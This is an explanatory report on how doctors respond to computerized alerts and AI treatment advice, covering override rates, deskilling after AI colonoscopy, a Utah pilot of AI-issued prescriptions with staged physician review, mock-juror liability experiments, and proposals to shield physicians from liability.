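Doctors had been ignoring computerized warnings for decades before chatbots arrived. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts, depending on the study, and more than 70% in most studies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, including more than three per inpatient drug order. Doctors overrode 95% of them and gave no reason for 38%.

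When doctors give a reason for overriding an alert, they usually say that they will monitor the patient or that the patient has taken the drug safely before. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, they chose "will monitor as recommended" for 44% of overrides, said they would adjust the dose for 17%, and said the patient had already tolerated the combination for 16%. Doctors picked these reasons from a menu, so the choices may reflect which option was quickest to click as well as what the doctor was thinking. Reviewers judged about a third of the overrides inappropriate. Some exposed patients to a serious drop in blood pressure or a dangerous effect on the heart.

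A high override rate does not by itself show underreliance. If nine alerts in ten are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides exactly those nine is using the system correctly. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Many recorded allergies were only an upset stomach, or the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%, too wide for a typical figure to be useful.

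Kidney alerts warn that a drug or dose may be unsafe because the patient's kidneys clear it too slowly. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of the overrides and considered only 29% appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed more than half of the alerts.

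The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which repeated false alarms get doctors into the habit of dismissing alerts, until they also dismiss one about a real danger. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this as a form of automatism. The kidney study fits this explanation, since the 40 prescribers who triggered the most kidney alerts overrode 91% of them, compared with 70% for the rest. But those prescribers may also have treated more patients with long-standing kidney disease, whose drugs they had already considered carefully.

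Fatigue is unlikely to be the only reason doctors reject alerts, because they respond very differently to the same alert in different patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these warnings overall, but only 40% when the patient had a history of taking such painkillers and 96% when the patient did not. So "the patient has tolerated it before" seems to be a real reason as well as a convenient menu option, though it is a weak reason if the danger builds up over months.

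Hospitals can make some alerts impossible to skip. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. These differences show that an alert's design strongly affects what doctors do. However, a mistaken mandatory alert can stop a drug that the patient needs.

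### Skill after the AI is switched off

Long-term use of AI could also change how well clinicians decide without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Finding adenomas is a detection task, but no study of treatment choice has measured loss of skill in routine care as directly.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was on for some days and off for others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop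 of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the effect is real, it appeared within months despite that experience.

The study had no group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Without such a group, it cannot estimate the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The adenoma detection rate fell at every centre,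 but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist.

Other doctors disputed what the drop means. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the task when software reliably does one part. They see this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. A second letter cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when they used AI, as if they were waiting for it to mark something.

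In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. They add that existing trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors perform worse when they work without it.

Later evidence suggests that clinicians can learn from AI rather than lose skills by using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with AI. The Kenyan clinicians also seem to have learned from their tool. Among those who could see its warnings, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Among those who could not, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Nobody then took the tool away, so these figures do not show how the clinicians would have managed without it.

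The timing of the advice might explain the difference. AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has made a decision, so the clinician can learn from it. Colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still looking for them, so it does part of the search. No study has compared the two arrangements directly.

### Prescriptions with less and less review

An AI in Utah goes further than any of these systems and can issue some prescriptions itself. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot that began on October 5. An AI from Nolla Health can prescribe for new acne patients without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.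 Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs that treat chronic conditions.

The number of harmful mistakes caught in this review depends on how often the AI makes them and how often the physician notices them. In several experiments, clinicians accepted about half of the wrong advice they saw. The table is based on the assumption that the reviewing physician also notices half of the harmful mistakes.

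| Harmful mistakes by the AI | Chance of catching at least one in the first 100 patients | In the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 patients | 92% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 patients | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 patients | 5% | 22% |

The early stages would therefore almost certainly reveal an AI that was frequently dangerous, but would probably miss a rare failure, such as one that affects only patients with an unusual skin condition. Even a physician who noticed every mistake would have only a 39% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure among 500 patients, so a clean record at that point is weak evidence that such failures don't exist. If the weekly sample later covered a tenth of prescriptions, the physician would catch about 5% of the harmful mistakes, and only after the patients had their prescriptions.

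The assumption that physicians notice half of unsafe recommendations may be too high or too low. Doctors in the sepsis simulation would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, but those were for extreme doses. In the virtual clinic, the doctor's final decision was potentially harmful in roughly 8 of the 13 visits where the AI's recommendation was potentially harmful, though these are weighted estimates based on very few reviewed cases. Physicians may also become less vigilant after approving many sensible recommendations in a row.

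Some mistakes do not appear in the record. The doctors in the virtual clinic did better than the AI partly because they talked to patients and looked at them. If the acne AI never asks whether a patient is pregnant, a physician who reads only its notes may not notice the omission, which makes approving a prescription a much weaker check than seeing the patient.

The restriction to skin treatments probably protects patients more than the review does, because most mistakes with an acne cream are mild and reversible. Renewing drugs for chronic conditions carries more risk, since a dose that was safe last year may be dangerous after a patient's kidneys have declined. But doctors often miss such declines too, as the kidney alerts show, so a fair test would compare the AI's renewals with doctors' renewals.

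Utah could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to their queue and withdrawing them before they reach a pharmacy. If physicians missed half of these, a clean review of the first 100 patients would be weak evidence that the AI is safe.

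## Surveys and mock trials on blame

A doctor deciding whether to approve an AI's prescription may consider blame as well as the patient. If the treatment does harm, a court or an employer may ask why the doctor followed or ignored the advice.

Fear of blame can push a doctor towards a recommendation even when it is the worse choice for the patient. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of serious harm if the doctor follows the software and a 4% chance if the doctor overrules it. Suppose also that when harm occurs, juries would blame half of the doctors who followed the advice and three quarters of those who overruled it. The doctor's risk of blame is then 2.5% for following and 3% for overruling, so the choice that is safer for the patient is riskier for the doctor. Overruling would carry a lower risk of blame only if it cut the chance of harm by more than a third. If jurors were instead harshest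 on doctors who departed from usual practice, fear of blame could push doctors away from a good but unusual recommendation.

Doctors worry about being blamed both for following AI recommendations and for rejecting them. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, quotes one psychiatrist asking, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would be at fault if the patient then died by suicide. Others feared the legal risk of disagreeing with it.

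Malpractice law does not yet settle the matter. It compares doctors with the customary standard of care, and Sánchez explains that using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. Doctors might therefore be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. According to the review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, but courts could eventually fault doctors for ignoring tools that have become standard.

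### Overruling an AI that was right

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who missed something that an AI had found. Their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, concerns diagnosis rather than treatment, but it is the best-known evidence on how jurors react when a doctor and an AI disagree. The 1,334 participants were American adults whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

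Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two invented lawsuits. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer, and the patient died after the delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and the researchers either told participants how often the AI made mistakes or did not.

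*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the bleeding case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Smaller shares did so when the AI had also missed it, although the radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same. Because the researchers split the sample five ways, each percentage has a margin of error of at least five points.

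Jurors may have reasoned that if software could detect the bleed, a careful radiologist should have seen it too. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If half of its flags are wrong, a radiologist has to dismiss many of them and will occasionally dismiss a correct one. Jurors who hear nothing about false alarms may assume that the software is almost always right. Fewer participants sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate, which fits this explanation. In a real trial, the radiologist's lawyers would have to get that figure into evidence, and the patient's lawyers might dispute it.

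Bernstein worries that radiologists will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans mainly to protect themselves. A doctor choosing a treatment could similarly prescribe a drug because the software recommended it and rejecting the recommendation would be hard to explain in court.

The team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors, split into two groups, judged the bleeding case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care in the version with one reading, compared with 53% in the version with two.

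The researchers did not ask jurors for their reasons. Jurors may have thought that reading the scan twice was more diligent, although missing a bleed twice is not obviously better than missing it once. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, Bernstein says that each practice must weigh the legal protection against the extra time. Doctors could also comply by only glancing at the scan the first time, which might make jurors more lenient without helping patients.

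### Following or rejecting advice about a dose

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice to use unusual treatments, because courts favour standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this claim in an experiment with a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults.

Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to suggest chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

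Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians, surveyed in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Americans, 2020 | Americans, repeat study | German public | German physicians |
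|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and so had the support of neither usual practice nor the AI. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the Americans in 2020 rated accepting the advice slightly higher than rejecting it, and each group in the repeat study rated the two about equally. Rejecting the non-standard advice therefore did not protect the doctor, which is evidence against the scholars' warning, at least for a hospital that already uses the AI routinely.

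In the first experiment, the AI's recommendation affected ratings more than whether the dose was standard. Whichever dose the doctor gave, the rating was about 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose added about 0.7 points. In the repeat study, the corresponding figures for Americans were only 0.4 and 0.3. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a successful replication, and the four decisions did rank in the same order, but the AI's recommendation had only about a third of the effect. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from the wording of the question or the choice of participants.

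On average, the German physicians were about 0.7 points more lenient than the American public. They also gave almost identical ratings to the two doctors who accepted the AI's advice, although one of those doctors had given five times the standard dose. The physicians all came from four university hospitals and may have less experience of lawsuits than court-appointed experts.

Tobia and colleagues point out that in the two scenarios people judged most reasonable, the doctor had accepted advice that was wrong for the patient. In the other two, the doctor had rejected correct advice. So participants were more forgiving of overreliance than of underreliance. A doctor who wanted only to avoid blame would usually accept standard advice, even for a patient with an unusual feature that made it unsuitable. As in the opening example, a large enough difference in the risk of harm would outweigh this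 incentive, because an unharmed patient has little reason to sue.

### What a mock verdict leaves out

Participants in these experiments read a short summary and answered questions online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case, which could weaken a first impression or spread it. Tobia and colleagues excluded 704 people, about a third of those who finished, nearly all for failing questions that checked whether they understood the case. Including everyone did not change the conclusions, but a court cannot exclude confused jurors this way.

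A fall in the ratings from 5.77 to 3.87 shows that people thought a decision less reasonable, but not how many would have made the doctor pay damages or how much. Most successful malpractice claims also settle without reaching a jury. Expected verdicts still influence those negotiations, so the experiments may be relevant to settlements, though only indirectly.

All of this evidence comes from three imaginary patients, one with a brain bleed, one with lung cancer and one with ovarian cancer. Jurors might judge differently if an AI had advised against an operation the patient wanted, or if the doctor had explained the disagreement to the patient beforehand.

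There are too few real cases to check the results against. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, with a reason beyond the fact that the system made it.

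Most importantly, these experiments did not observe doctors making decisions. Doctors may not know how jurors would react, or may not think about it while treating a patient. Liability could still affect them through hospital policies and insurers' advice, as Tacconelli and colleagues suggest. In Liu and Wu's trial, the closest test of behaviour, telling physicians they were fully responsible made no difference to their accuracy.

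### What colleagues think of a doctor who uses AI

Most treatment decisions never lead to a lawsuit, but colleagues see many of them. Colleagues' opinions affect a doctor's referrals and career, so the doctor may care about them more often than about a jury's opinion.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, most of them physicians. Each read one of three randomly assigned accounts of a doctor prescribing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The prescription was the same in all three, but the doctor either did not use AI, used generative AI as the main aid in deciding, or used it as an extra check.

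| Rating of the doctor | No AI | AI as main aid | AI as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 3.79 | 4.99 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 3.71 | 4.94 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.08 | 3.72 |

Describing the AI as a check recovered roughly half of the loss on each measure. The same clinicians thought less of a colleague for using generative AI even though they rated it as somewhat useful for making assessments accurate (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised for their hospital as more useful (4.96).

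The penalty may not be specific to AI. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who sought advice seemed less competent, and their survey did not include a doctor who consulted a textbook or a specialist for comparison. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those who chose to answer may have had unusually strong views. They answered in August and September 2024, when fewer doctors used chatbots, so the penalty could be smaller now. The clinicians were also rating a fictional doctor they knew only through one prescription.

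Colleagues and mock jurors seem to give doctors opposite incentives. Colleagues rated a doctor lower for relying on AI, while jurors were harsher on one who had rejected its advice. A doctor who fears both judgments has a reason to use AI privately and leave it out of the notes, which would make mistakes harder to trace.

Both groups had a more favourable view of a doctor who used AI to check an independent judgement. But the trials that compared the order of advice did not find that making the judgement first clearly improved accuracy, so the order that best protects a doctor's reputation may not be best for patients.

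### Rules for the human reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

In the United States, some decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, so they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in its guidance on decision support. The agency is also considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), but it does not oversee medical AI that falls outside the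 definition.

Both sets of rules give the reviewer the means to catch a mistake, but the reviewer may still miss it. The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment often followed false alarms, even though they knew the alerts could be wrong and had a drug reference on screen.

### The call for a liability shield

Doctors' organisations object that the law may hold clinicians responsible for AI mistakes that nobody could reasonably have caught. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can pass the cost of a claim from the vendor to its customers.

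In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Where a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA argues that the organisation should be responsible for the resulting harm.

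In one of its examples, an AI makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician might have no way to verify which information it used. Blaming the physician would do little to prevent this. Existing contracts can still expose the physician to liability. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

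The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in the outcome, but others also think physicians get too much of the blame. Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to the belief that the human operator controls the technology.

A liability shield's effect on treatment would depend on its wording. If using a product "as intended" came to mean following its recommendation, the law would protect a doctor who accepted bad advice but not one who rejected advice and, by bad luck, had a poor outcome. In the mock trials, doctors faced pressure to agree with the software, and this wording would strengthen that pressure. A shield that also covered doctors who overruled the software for a sound, recorded reason would not favour either choice.
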